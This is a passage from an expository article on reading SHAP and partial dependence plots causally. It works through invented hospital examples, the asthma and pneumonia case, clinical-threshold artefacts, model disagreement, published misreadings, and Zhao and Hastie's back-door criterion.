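That advice has an exception. Suppose the invented hospital instead schedules its 100 operations in random order, with 25 in each combination of early or late start and simple or complex operation. Complex operations still take 180 minutes and simple ones 60, so early and late operations both average 120 minutes.

An analyst receives only the records from a quality audit. The audit covers every complex operation, and every early one because a morning delay affects the rest of the day, so the file omits the 25 late simple operations. Early operations in the file still average 120 minutes, but the late ones are all complex and average 180. A model trained on start time alone would describe the file correctly, and its plot would show late operations taking an hour longer.

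In the diagram, start time and complexity each have an arrow to the audit, and complexity also has an arrow to duration. Selecting cases by whether they were audited makes start time and complexity correlated, although neither influences the other and nothing influences both. The same thing happens if the analyst has all 100 records and adds a column for whether each operation was audited. Among the audited operations, the late ones again last an hour longer. Including this column creates the kind of false effect that keeping a column was supposed to prevent.

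Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a real case of selection in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They trained a model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Newborns up to two months old had a risk score of −0.04, larger in magnitude than the +0.03 for patients aged 90 and over. The researchers attribute the newborns' low score partly to hospitals keeping babies who are at risk. The only babies in the data are those whom doctors judged well enough to leave, so the low score is no reason to send the others home.

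### An outcome that influences the feature

The outcome can also cause the feature. Suppose the invented hospital records how much anaesthetic gas each patient received, and the machine uses one unit per minute. Complexity determines the duration, and the duration determines the gas, so a model could predict every duration perfectly from the gas column. Its plot would show the predicted duration rising by one minute per unit of gas, but giving a patient less gas would not shorten the operation.

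A ranking of features by Shapley value cannot distinguish this case from one in which the feature is a real cause. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) shows why by connecting Shapley values with conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. In the original hospital, start time and duration are independent given complexity.

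SHAP values divide a single prediction among the columns, while the Shapley values here divide the accuracy of the best possible predictions over a whole dataset. Ma and Tourani assume that independence in the data always comes from a missing arrow in the causal graph, never from effects that happen to cancel out. Under these assumptions, a column improves the prediction regardless of which others are already included if and only if it is a direct cause or a direct effect of the outcome, so this condition can't distinguish causes from effects.

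A column that is neither can still come first in the ranking. In Ma and Tourani's example, A, B and C are independent causes of the outcome T, and a fourth column, S, has the same causes but no arrow to or from T:

T = A + B + C + noise,  S = A + B + C + other noise.

S could be the length of a patient's stay and T the length of the operation, if three kinds of difficulty determined both. All five random terms have the same variance. The table gives the average gain in R², the share of the variation in T that a linear model explains.

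| Columns already in the model | Gain from adding S | Gain from adding A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 0.250 |
| One | 0.333 | 0.174 |
| Two | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Three | 0 | 0.125 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.255 | 0.165 |

S ranks first because it summarises all three causes, which helps when few other columns are present. Once A, B and C are in the model, S adds nothing, but removing A from the full model lowers R² from 0.75 to 0.625. An analyst who kept only the columns with the highest Shapley values could therefore keep S and drop a column whose removal makes the fit worse.

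In a second example, a variable C influences A and B, which directly cause the outcome. Neither A nor B is much use without the other, but C provides information about both. C's Shapley value is 0.219, more than the combined 0.181 of A and B. C is at least a real cause here, so someone who misread the values would be wrong about which causes are direct.

This result applies to importance rankings more than to individual dots. A linear model trained on enough data with all four columns of the first example would give S a coefficient of about zero, and an interventional SHAP plot for S would be flat. A conditional SHAP plot would not be flat, because it assigns importance to columns the model doesn't use. *Markov-Boundary Consistent Feature Attribution* proposes a method for this problem that aims to account for both causal structure and predictive power without requiring the analyst to supply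 the diagram. The "Markov boundary" is the smallest set of columns that contains all the available information about the outcome. In the first example, that set is A, B and C.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Another complication in medical records is that doctors treat the patients they think are in danger. In the 1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

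Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Asthmatics may also have reached care sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The diagram has one arrow from asthma to a higher risk of death, and a path from asthma through intensive care to a lower risk. The effect through intensive care was larger, and the table had no column for the care patients received.

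The low predicted risk was therefore correct for asthmatics who received the usual care. It might even be right about the overall effect of asthma in hospitals that respond to it this way. But the project's purpose was to use the predictions to decide who would receive that care. If a hospital had sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk, it would have withheld the care that kept their risk low.

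The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The team still used logistic regression because, although they knew how to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, they did not know what other similar rules the network might have learned.

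In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and 1,542 deaths. They trained an additive model with a curve for each feature and ten pairwise interactions. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846, and its graph for asthma showed the lower risk directly. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also misleadingly showed lower risk. Nobody in the original project had noticed those two patterns, which supports the team's decision not to trust a network they could not interpret.

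An expert can edit such a model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it to show a higher risk. Deleting it only makes asthma neutral, which still understates the risk if untreated asthmatics are at much greater risk. To redraw it, the expert would need another source for the right height, because the dataset contains only hospital inpatients and no asthmatics who stayed at home.

The explanation is plausible, but it comes from knowledge of hospital practice, since the data did not record treatment. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) again analysed pneumonia records from this project, which came from 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. After adjusting for the other columns, they found that the odds of dying were 20 per cent lower with asthma, 18 per cent lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30 per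 cent lower with a history of chest pain. The result did not depend on the type of model.

### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often begin a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number. Suppose an untreated patient's risk of death is 2 per cent for each unit of some blood test, treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat everyone with a reading of 5 or more. Just below 5, the risk is almost 10 per cent. At 5 it drops to 5 per cent, and it does not return to 10 per cent until the reading reaches 10. A dependence plot would show a sudden fall at 5, although a higher reading is always more dangerous for an untreated patient.

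If doctors follow the threshold loosely, the plot shows a hump instead of a sudden fall, with the risk rising, falling and perhaps rising again. Lengerich and colleagues reproduced both shapes in simulations that combined four kinds of treatment benefit with doctors following a threshold strictly or loosely.

They then looked for these shapes in real data by training additive boosted-tree models, which can represent sudden jumps that smoother models would blur. To test for a jump, they replaced it with a short sloping line and checked whether the model fitted the patients' outcomes less well. To find humps, they looked for places where a curve rose and then fell. They ignored dips, because a healthy range in the middle of a scale produces one. They estimated confidence intervals by training each model on 100 resampled versions of the data.

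In the pneumonia records, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. It also rose quickly as blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed level up to 80. But patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL were less likely to die, even though creatinine is another waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

The pneumonia data don't record treatments, so the researchers turned to intensive-care records from a single American hospital over three decades. They used three versions of the database, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. In all three, the risk of death rose as blood sodium went above 145 mEq/L but began to fall at 150, the usual boundary for a moderate excess. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The newest version also records treatments, and doctors gave more water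 and electrolytes to patients above 150.

In the newest data, risk is highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and drops sharply at very high levels. Use of continuous dialysis jumps at 3 and again at 6. The researchers conclude that dialysis and closer monitoring have made the sickest kidney patients safer than many who are less sick. Another possible explanation is that some patients with very high creatinine have had kidney disease for years and were already on dialysis. A very high reading would be normal for them, while a reading of 4 in someone else could signal sudden kidney failure.

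### What the curves reveal about medical practice

These curves would mislead a biologist who wanted to know the effect of sodium on survival, but a hospital manager could still learn a good deal from them about how the hospital treats people. A fall in risk at 150 suggests that patients' care changes at that number. If the treatment works as well as it seems to, some patients just below the threshold might also benefit from it. Lengerich and colleagues recommend using the curves this way, which takes advantage of the confounding that normally spoils such data.

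Comparing curves over time can also show whether care has changed. In the oldest intensive-care data, risk rose steeply between 20 and 35 mg/dL of blood urea nitrogen, but the rise was much smaller in later versions. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, while one at 80 remained. In the pneumonia data, the pattern around 40 mg/dL of blood urea nitrogen was sharper for men than for women, and the researchers suggest that doctors applied the threshold more strictly to men.

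Some curves reflect how hospitals record information. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients with a blood urea nitrogen of zero. Zero meant that nobody had done the test or that the result was assumed to be normal, so these patients probably looked well. The graph for heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found no recorded rates in that range because the hospitals had coded them all as zero, which affected 91 per cent of the patients.

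But a jump is only a reason to investigate. In the same model, predicted risk rises at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement and changes in health insurance explain the first rise, and whether the second occurs because doctors treat people over 85 differently. They also consider that the second rise could be an artefact of the model, whose error bars are wide at that age. Even when risk falls at the threshold where a treatment starts, the patients on either side may differ in other ways. Lengerich and colleagues accept that only prospective studies, which follow new patients, could establish that the thresholds cause the excess deaths.

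### Equally accurate models with different curves

Each plot describes only one model, and another model with the same accuracy may have a different plot. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

A feature's importance can differ greatly between models. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first of 20 in importance in one model and eleventh in another, although the models were almost equally accurate.

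*Beyond the Single-Best Model* trained up to about 20 models on each of 35 datasets and kept those with an error within 5 per cent of the lowest. It then measured how much of the best model's partial dependence curve lay inside the 95 per cent interval around the average curve. The share was below 70 per cent in 15 of the 29 datasets for which there is a figure. On a dataset of forest fires, 21 of the 22 models were kept, and only 14 per cent of the best model's curve lay inside the interval.

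These figures probably make the disagreement look worse than it is. The interval shows the uncertainty of the average curve, so it shrinks as the number of models grows, even if the individual curves stay equally far apart. With 20 curves normally distributed around their average, it would contain only about a third of them at any point. With two models, it stretches from one curve to the other, so the best model's curve is always inside, and the datasets with exactly two models have coverage of 96 to 100 per cent. The shrinking interval may also explain part of the paper's finding that coverage falls as the share of good models rises, a correlation of −0.53. The spread of the individual curves would be a better measure of disagreement.

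Some disagreement comes from the explanation method. The tree-based shortcut for SHAP values depends on the order of a tree's splits, and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) shows that this can give a contribution opposite signs in two trees with identical predictions. Analysts comparing models should therefore use a method that depends only on the models' predictions.

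Accurate models can all produce similar curves for a feature even when those curves don't show its causal effect. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats consistent curves as strong evidence that an effect is a stable feature of the underlying phenomenon, which is reasonable if "effect" means an association in the data. In the retention simulation, most accurate models would probably show renewals rising with bug reports, because customers who report more bugs really do renew more often. Their curves for advertising are more likely to differ, since some models could rely on advertising and others on usage and the last upgrade. Comparing models can therefore expose a choice between redundant columns, but not a confounder that is missing from all of the models.

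## How do researchers and users read these plots in practice?

A reader of these plots can misunderstand the model, for instance by misjudging which way its prediction moves when a feature changes. A reader can also understand the model correctly but mistake its behavior for a causal effect in the world. Published papers contain both mistakes, and it can be hard to tell which one an author has made.

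### Claims in business research

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reviews how business researchers use SHAP and LIME, an older method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. The team found more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that mentioned either method, and screened them until it had 150 that used one to explain a model. Of these, 91 per cent used SHAP.

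In 63 of the papers, or 42 per cent, the authors clearly drew conclusions about the data from an explanation of the model. Another 15 per cent had ambiguous wording. Some authors took a positive SHAP value to mean that a feature raises the outcome, and others advised managers or policy makers to act on the features with the highest SHAP values.

Top journals do not seem to have filtered these claims out. They published about 76 per cent of the 63 papers that made them, close to their 73 per cent share of the whole sample (109 of 150). Sorting papers by their wording takes judgment, so the 42 per cent is a rough figure, and it applies only to business research.

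### Do the signs match the true effects?

To test such conclusions, the same researchers simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and a known approval rule. They trained a neural network that classified about 86 per cent of the test cases correctly, then checked how often a feature's SHAP value had the same sign as its true effect. For 100 applicants, the SHAP values did no better than random numbers. They repeated the test on 100 simulated datasets with independent features and no noise. In datasets with more than 20 features, SHAP values generally had the right sign less than half the time.

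These results are less damaging to dependence plots than they sound. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, so a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative SHAP value in every case where it is below average. If 60 + 60S + 60C were the true rule for the invented hospital and a model had learned it perfectly, the plot would correctly rise by 60 minutes, but the sign test would count all 50 late operations as errors and give a perfect explanation a score of 50 per cent.

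The scores below 50 per cent may come from the scoring rule. The researchers drew the coefficients from the whole numbers between −10 and 10, so if zero was among them, about one feature in 21 had no effect. For such a feature, a SHAP value counted as correct only if it was less than 1 per cent of the largest one for that case. If the SHAP values never met this condition, the expected score would be 20/21 × 50, or about 48 per cent.

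So the test mostly detects misunderstandings of the model. Someone who concludes from a negative SHAP value that the feature lowers the outcome has misread the value, even apart from any question of causation.

In one of the paper's examples, a simulated applicant called John has a negative SHAP value for being married, even though being married slightly helps an application under the true rule. The network had probably learned a different rule. John is above average on this feature, so a below-average value does not explain the negative sign.

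The researchers correct for the sign change below the average by dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average. In a linear model, this gives back the coefficient. More generally, it gives the slope of a line from the average to the dot, which is closer to what a reader takes from a dependence plot but is unstable when the feature's value is near its average. With this correction, the average correlation between the SHAP ranking of the features and the true ranking rose from near zero to about 0.6.

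The remaining errors are more worrying, because some features often had the wrong sign even when the network had an AUC of 0.99. When an applicant's chance of having a cosigner depended on being married, the corrected values almost never had the right sign for marriage. A network with two hidden units instead of 100 predicted almost as well and had more accurate explanations, which suggests that the problem comes partly from what the larger network learned.

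The researchers also tried the correction on real home-loan applications, treating the coefficients of a published regression as the truth. It significantly improved the signs for 10 of the 12 features. But a regression can omit a confounder just as easily as a SHAP analysis can, so this result shows only that the two methods agree, not that either is right.

### What readers infer from a plot

Published wording is only indirect evidence of what people understand. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists directly. They observed 11 working with SHAP and with the plots of an additive model, and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed about the model.

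Few researchers have run studies of this kind. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) bases the figure in its title on a search of Scopus, a large database of scientific papers. It also cites an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested an explanation method on users. There is therefore little evidence on whether a warning, training or a different plot design changes what readers infer. For example, the explanation cards of Günther and colleagues have not yet been tested on readers.

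In a good experiment, researchers would ask each reader two questions about the same plot, such as the invented hospital's start-time plot for the model trained without the complexity column. They would first ask how the prediction changes if someone enters a late start instead of an early one, and the correct answer is that it falls by 72 minutes. They would then ask how much time the hospital would save by moving an early operation to a late slot, and the correct answer is that this cannot be worked out from the plot.

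Half the readers would see a warning next to the plot. A successful warning would improve their answers to the question about the world without worsening their answers to the question about the model. If the warning simply made readers suspicious of the whole plot, their answers about the world might improve while their answers about the model got worse.

### Three studies of surgery

In a 2020 preprint, researchers at a hospital in Taiwan described a boosted-tree model based on about 142,000 operations. They wrote that older surgeons "took shorter time to complete the surgery" in complex cases. The claim is based largely on a plot of SHAP interaction values between the surgeon's age and the number of procedures. Interaction values leave out a feature's main effect, so the plot does not even show that the model predicts shorter operations for older surgeons.

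If the main effect points the same way, the researchers can say that their model predicts shorter durations for older surgeons in these cases, but not that age or experience speeds up surgery. The table did not identify individual surgeons, so age may partly stand in for particular surgeons and the cases they take. The researchers recommend adding years of experience and whether the surgeon operated or acted as a consultant.

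They also found longer durations for patients whose hypertension status was unknown, and suggested that knowing it may be critical to managing surgical time. Knowing the status might help with forecasting, but recording it would not shorten an operation.

Gabriel, Harjai and colleagues (2023), in *An Ensemble Learning Approach to Improving Prediction of Case Duration*, analysed 3,189 spine operations by three surgeons in San Diego. Body mass index (BMI) and spinal fusion were consistently the two most important features by SHAP value. The researchers suggest that higher BMI may be associated with longer operations because of "additional technical and positioning challenges".

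This is plausible, and they word it cautiously. But they rank the features by importance and do not publish a dependence plot for BMI, and readers cannot tell from importance alone whether the predicted duration rises with BMI. In their linear regression, each unit of BMI added 0.38 minutes, with a standard error of 0.52. For a difference of 10 units, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −6 to 14 minutes, in operations that lasted 336 minutes on average.

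The regression fitted much less well than the boosted trees, with an R² of 0.34 against 0.77, so it may have missed a curve or an interaction. Alternatively, BMI may have ranked first because it was the only finely graded column in the table. Trees can use such a column to pick out individual patients and fit their durations, which would raise its SHAP values even if it barely improved accuracy on new patients. Retraining without BMI and comparing the errors would help to decide between these explanations.

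Gabriel and colleagues describe the features as candidates for further study, which their design supports. Their methods section makes a less justified claim, that if a model predicts well, we can assume the features it identifies may matter to the actual outcome. The simulated subscribers are a counterexample, since advertising was among the model's top features but had no effect on renewal.

Sha, Huangfu and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based predictive model for postoperative pulmonary complications in lung cancer*, are more careful about lymph node dissection, the removal of nodes near the tumour. Of their 1,097 patients, 281 had lung complications after surgery, and dissection was one of the two leading features by SHAP value. The researchers warn repeatedly against reading it causally, because surgeons decide on dissection partly according to how advanced the disease is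 and how difficult the operation turns out to be.

They are less careful about the other features. They refer to risk factors and protective factors, and say that the SHAP analysis offers "actionable insights for intervention strategies", including help to stop smoking and better control of blood glucose. Both may well be good advice, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The model's columns record a history of smoking and a diagnosis of diabetes, and neither changes when a patient quits smoking or controls their blood glucose.

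Anaesthesia time illustrates the danger of causal readings. Longer anaesthesia goes with lower odds of complications in the regression with several features (odds ratio 0.96), but prolonged anaesthesia raises the predicted risk in the SHAP analysis of a single patient. Anaesthesia and surgery last about equally long, so different models can attribute different shares of the prediction to each. The researchers recognise this overlap, but a reader who took both results as causal would get contradictory advice.

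Elsewhere, Sha and colleagues say that SHAP "does not constitute causal evidence" for interventions, and they call the patterns in their dependence plots exploratory. Their design supports using the predicted risk to decide which patients need closer attention, once other hospitals have confirmed its accuracy. At their recommended threshold of 30 per cent predicted risk, the model identified 59 per cent of the test patients who had complications and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of those who did not.

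### Caveats in medical papers

Other recent medical papers give similar warnings. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a birth. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* notes that influential predictors may be markers of severe disease. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, about brain haemorrhage, states in a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis" that SHAP does not infer causality.

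The lung-cancer study shows that a paper can include a caveat and still use causal wording elsewhere. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* notes that authors may describe important features as causes of disease without realising it. Medical authors were already using causal wording before SHAP plots became common. For *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, three reviewers rated the wording of 1,170 articles published between 2010 and 2019. They found no causal implication in 13.8 per cent and a weak one in 34.2 per cent, which leaves about half with a stronger one. These figures cover health research in general, so the rate among papers with SHAP plots could differ.

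*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for patients with sepsis, found explanations in 64 studies, usually as a ranking of features for the whole dataset. Few studies linked these explanations to treatment decisions, and a misreading does less harm if nobody acts on it. Exposure to vasopressors, which are drugs for patients in shock, was among the predictors the studies highlighted most often. It could raise a model's predicted risk even if the drugs save lives.

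*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites two items of TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, as requiring transparent explanation and an evaluation of fairness. It recommends SHAP and suggests adding other methods, such as LIME, to confirm that the results are robust. Agreement between two methods can support an interpretation of the model, but both will attribute importance to a proxy if the model relies on one. In the loan simulation, averaging SHAP and LIME explanations of one model was not an effective way to bring them closer to the true effects. Making the model the subject of the sentence would help more. For example, a dependence plot can support the claim that "the model predicts longer operations for patients with a high BMI."

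### Plots as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers defend these plots as a way to find hypotheses to test. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) estimates how common this use is. Its researchers collected 1,151 papers from Scopus with search terms that included "SHAP" and "scientific discovery", filtered the abstracts with language models, and inspected 111 papers by hand. They identified 56 papers that used explanations to form scientific hypotheses, 39 of them with SHAP. The 56 papers are 4.9 per cent of the search results, which the researchers call a lower bound because the filter may have missed some papers. This figure does not measure how common the practice is in science as a whole.

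*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* accepts this use, though it criticizes the others, as long as researchers follow up with a more suitable method. Its example is a study of restaurants by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that predict survival and then estimated their effects with causal forests, which are designed for that purpose. This is much better than stopping at the plot, but a causal forest trained on the same table still cannot adjust for a confounder that the table lacks.

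The defence also holds only if the plots point to hypotheses worth testing, and they may not. A company that tested the simulated subscribers' features in order of importance would have started with three whose plots were misleading. Some feature will also rank first even if none of the features in the table affects the outcome.

A useful hypothesis from a plot makes a prediction that could prove false and that a rival explanation does not make. Suppose a plot shows that a model predicts longer spine operations for patients with a high BMI. If this is because these patients are harder to position, much of the extra time should come before the first incision, but if it is because they tend to have more extensive operations, most of it should come afterwards. A hospital that records the time of the first incision could check this without changing anyone's treatment.

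Researchers should write down the prediction in advance, test it on operations the model was not trained on, and report how many other ideas they tried. If they run independent tests on 20 features that have no effect, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. Testing on new data helps protect against chance findings, but not against an unrecorded confounder.

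## When may a dependence plot be read as a causal effect?

A partial dependence plot can show a causal effect if the model's other columns are the right ones to adjust for and the model is accurate enough. Zhao and Hastie concluded this after noticing that Friedman's 2001 formula for the plot matches Pearl's 1993 formula for estimating causal effects without an experiment.

### Two matching formulas

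Let x be a value of the feature X, R the model's other columns and f the model. Friedman's formula is

PD(x) = ∫ f(x, r) dP(r).

This is the same average as before, written as an integral in which P(r) gives how common each set of other values r is in the whole population. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = ∫ E[Y | X = x, R = r] dP(r).

The left side is the average outcome Y if someone set X to x in every case. On the right, E[Y | X = x, R = r] is the average outcome among observed cases with X = x and R = r, and the weights P(r) are the same as Friedman's.

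Friedman's formula differs from Pearl's only in using the prediction f(x, r) in place of the average outcome. A model trained to minimise squared error estimates that average, so the two formulas give the same result if the model is accurate.

The match doesn't always hold for Friedman's shortcut for trees, which can return the plain averages when features are correlated. An analyst who wants a causal reading should therefore check which calculation the software uses.

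### What has to hold

Pearl's formula gives the causal effect if the columns in R meet the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

1. R contains no descendant of X, meaning nothing that X influences directly or through other variables.
2. R blocks every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path is a route through the causal diagram that begins with an arrow pointing into X. The route can run along the other arrows in either direction.

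Including a confounder blocks the path that runs through it. A collider, such as the quality audit in the earlier example, is a variable that two arrows on the path point to. It blocks the path when the analyst leaves it out, but including it or anything it influences can open the path.

A variable can be a confounder on one path and a collider on another, as in one of Zhao and Hastie's diagrams. Suppose the choice of surgeon affects both an operation's start time and its duration. The hospital gives its senior surgeon the private patients, who also get early slots, and the difficult cases, which take longer. Adjusting for the surgeon removes that confounding but introduces a correlation between start time and difficulty. A patient on the senior surgeon's list who isn't private is probably there because the case is difficult, so the later operations on that list tend to be the difficult ones.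 The analyst has to adjust for private status or difficulty as well.

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram and check the back-door criterion, and a suitable plot, such as a PDP or ICE plot. The diagram is usually the hardest to get, because people who collect data for prediction seldom record why each column has the values it does.

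A causal reading requires the model to be right at every combination of values that the plot uses, including rare ones that hardly affect its accuracy score. A good score therefore doesn't fully meet the requirement about prediction, as the false effect of advertising in the simulated subscriptions showed.

Estimating an effect from records also depends on three assumptions about the world:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** The recorded columns are enough to block every back-door path. The data cannot confirm this, because the variable that would disprove it is missing.
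- **Consistency.** An operation that started early took as long as it would have taken if someone had assigned it an early start. This can fail if "early start" covers different arrangements. If a planner creates new early slots by opening another room with a borrowed team, past early operations are a poor guide to how long the new ones will last. Moving one operation must also not change the length of the others.
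- **Overlap.** Every kind of case occurs with every value of the feature.

### Adjusting the hundred operations

In the invented hospital, the only back-door path from start time to duration runs through complexity, and start time influences nothing, so adjusting for complexity is enough. Half of all the operations are complex, which gives both kinds a weight of 0.5:

E[Y | do(S = 1)] = 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 = 120 minutes,

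E[Y | do(S = 0)] = 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 = 120 minutes.

The effect of an early start is 120 − 120 = 0 minutes, which is correct. The plain comparison uses the same four group averages but weights them by the mix at each start time, so it gives a false gap of 72 minutes.

The PDP of a model that has learned the true rule, 60 + 120C, is flat at 120 minutes. The earlier example model, 60 + 30S + 60C + 60SC, has the same columns and causal diagram, but its PDP rises by 60 minutes. Its columns meet the back-door criterion, so the false effect comes entirely from its poor predictions.

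### Missing columns, and columns that should be missing

If the table has no complexity column, nothing blocks the back-door path. The PDP then shows the whole 72-minute gap, however well the model fits.

Adding a column can also make the causal reading wrong. Suppose that in the invented hospital, staff hand over to colleagues at a change of shift in 80 per cent of late operations and 20 per cent of early ones, whatever the complexity, and each handover adds 20 minutes. A late start now lengthens an operation by (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 minutes on average. The PDP for a model trained on start time and complexity shows this difference, with 124 minutes for early starts and 136 for late ones. A model that also has a column for handovers predicts more accurately, but its start-time plot is flat, because the PDP varies the start time without changing whether each operation had a handover.

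In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen simulated several simple systems of this kind, each with a feature X, another column Z and an outcome Y. He trained random forests on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 rows with three levels of noise, and repeated each combination 20 times. To find the true curve, he set X to each value in turn and recalculated everything that depended on it.

When X influenced Y only through Z, raising X by 1 raised Y by 1 on average. The PDPs showed a much weaker effect, and in four of the nine combinations they sloped downwards. A perfect model would have had a flat PDP, and Dassen doesn't explain the downward slopes. When X also influenced Y directly, the simulation's equations imply a total slope of 2, or 1 if Z stays fixed. The PDPs rose, but not steeply enough to match the total effect.

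The PDPs were close to the true curve when Z was a confounder, except at the ends of the range, where there were few rows. They were close because the forest had Z as a feature, which blocked the back-door path from X through Z to Y. Without that feature, the plots would have shown a slope of nearly 2 instead of 1 at the lower noise levels. Dassen mistakenly attributes the success to the absence of a back-door path.

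### Combinations that never occur

Suppose the hospital does all 50 complex operations early and all 50 simple ones late. Pearl's formula now needs the average duration of late complex operations, and there are none. Two very different models fit the records perfectly:

| Model | Errors on the records | PDP, late start | PDP, early start | Apparent effect of an early start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
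| 60 + 120C | None | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 60 + 120S | None | 60 | 180 | 120 |

More records of the same kind would not help to choose between them. An ALE plot would have the same difficulty, because with only two start times it would also rely on the model's predictions of how long an early simple or a late complex operation takes. The analyst can narrow the question to types of operation that occur at both times, or find records from a period when the hospital scheduled differently.

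Overlap can also be too weak without failing completely. Few of the simulated subscribers with the same usage and last upgrade differed noticeably in advertising, so the model had little data for telling the three features apart.

### Examples with real data

Zhao and Hastie applied their causal reading of dependence plots to three public datasets. They say their causal diagrams rest only on their own judgment, so the results are best taken as illustrations.

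In the first dataset, which covers 506 areas around Boston, they examined how air pollution, measured by the concentration of nitric oxides, affects the median home price. They assumed that pollution influences none of the other columns, such as crime, rooms per home and distance from the city, and that these columns block every back-door path. The PDPs of a random forest, a boosted tree model and a Bayesian tree model suggested that prices hardly respond to pollution until it reaches about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then drop. The Bayesian model's curve also had an odd shape between 0.6 and 0.7.

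Economists who studied the same data in 1978 assumed that home values change smoothly with air quality. If the sudden drop is causal, it counts against this assumption. Nearly all the curves in the forest's ICE plot drop at the same place and by a similar amount, so the forest applies much the same rule to every area. But the curves would also drop this way if pollution above 0.67 marked a group of districts that are cheaper for an unrecorded reason. Zhao and Hastie accept that confounding may explain the drop.

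Distance from the city's employment centres needed different treatment because a home's location probably comes before the other columns in the causal order. They therefore took the plain relationship between distance and price as the total effect, with higher prices further out. The forest's ICE curves slope the other way. For two areas that are alike in crime and everything else recorded, the forest predicts a higher price for the one nearer the centres, although the difference is substantial only very close to them. This would make sense if people like short journeys to work but dislike other things about the inner city. Reading the ICE curves as a direct effect of distance also requires assuming that nothing unrecorded influences both prices and the intermediate columns, such as crime.

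The second dataset describes 398 car models from 1970 to 1982. Cars with different acceleration differ greatly in fuel economy, but the PDPs show only a small effect once the predictive models account for weight, horsepower and the other columns. The direction of the effect also differs across the three predictive models, so the safest conclusion is that the data contain little evidence of an effect.

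The third dataset consists of 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable. Editors usually choose the keywords and the title near the end of their work, so Zhao and Hastie treated all the other columns as possible confounders. Articles with more keywords got more shares, but in the PDP the increase was smaller and stopped at about four keywords. Shares differed by up to 30 per cent depending on the emotional tone of the title, but by no more than 10 per cent in the PDP. Articles with positive titles got more shares than those with negative ones, but in the PDP the two did about equally well, and both did better than neutral titles.

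We would expect the effects to shrink like this if the other columns remove some confounding, but the shrinkage doesn't show that the remaining effect is free of it. For instance, the news of the day could influence both a title's tone and the number of shares. Zhao and Hastie recommend using PDPs to suggest causal hypotheses and then testing them with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

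### Why each feature needs its own adjustment

Analysts often train one model and make a dependence plot for each column. It is usually wrong to read all of these plots as total effects, even when the table includes every confounder.

In the car data, Zhao and Hastie place acceleration last in the causal order because a car's weight and engine influence it, so its plot should adjust for all the other columns. They place country of origin first because it influences engine size and everything else about the car. Its total effect therefore needs no adjustment, and a simple comparison shows that Japanese cars go furthest on a gallon, followed by European and then American cars. The American engines were more than twice as large on average as the others. The forest's ICE plot, which holds engine size and the other columns fixed, shows the same order but only slight differences.

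Both comparisons are useful, but a model trained on every column gives only the comparison that holds engine size fixed. Someone who read all its plots as total effects would conclude that country of origin hardly matters.

The same problem occurs in the invented hospital with shift changes. In a model trained on start time and complexity, the start-time plot shows the total effect of a late start, 12 minutes. The complexity plot shows a difference of 120 minutes between complex and simple operations with the same start time. But planners tend to schedule operations early because they are complex, which avoids some handovers. If a simple operation became complex before the planners scheduled it, its expected length would rise from 60 + 4 + 0.8 × 12 = 73.6 minutes to 180 + 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 186.4, a total effect of 112.8 minutes.

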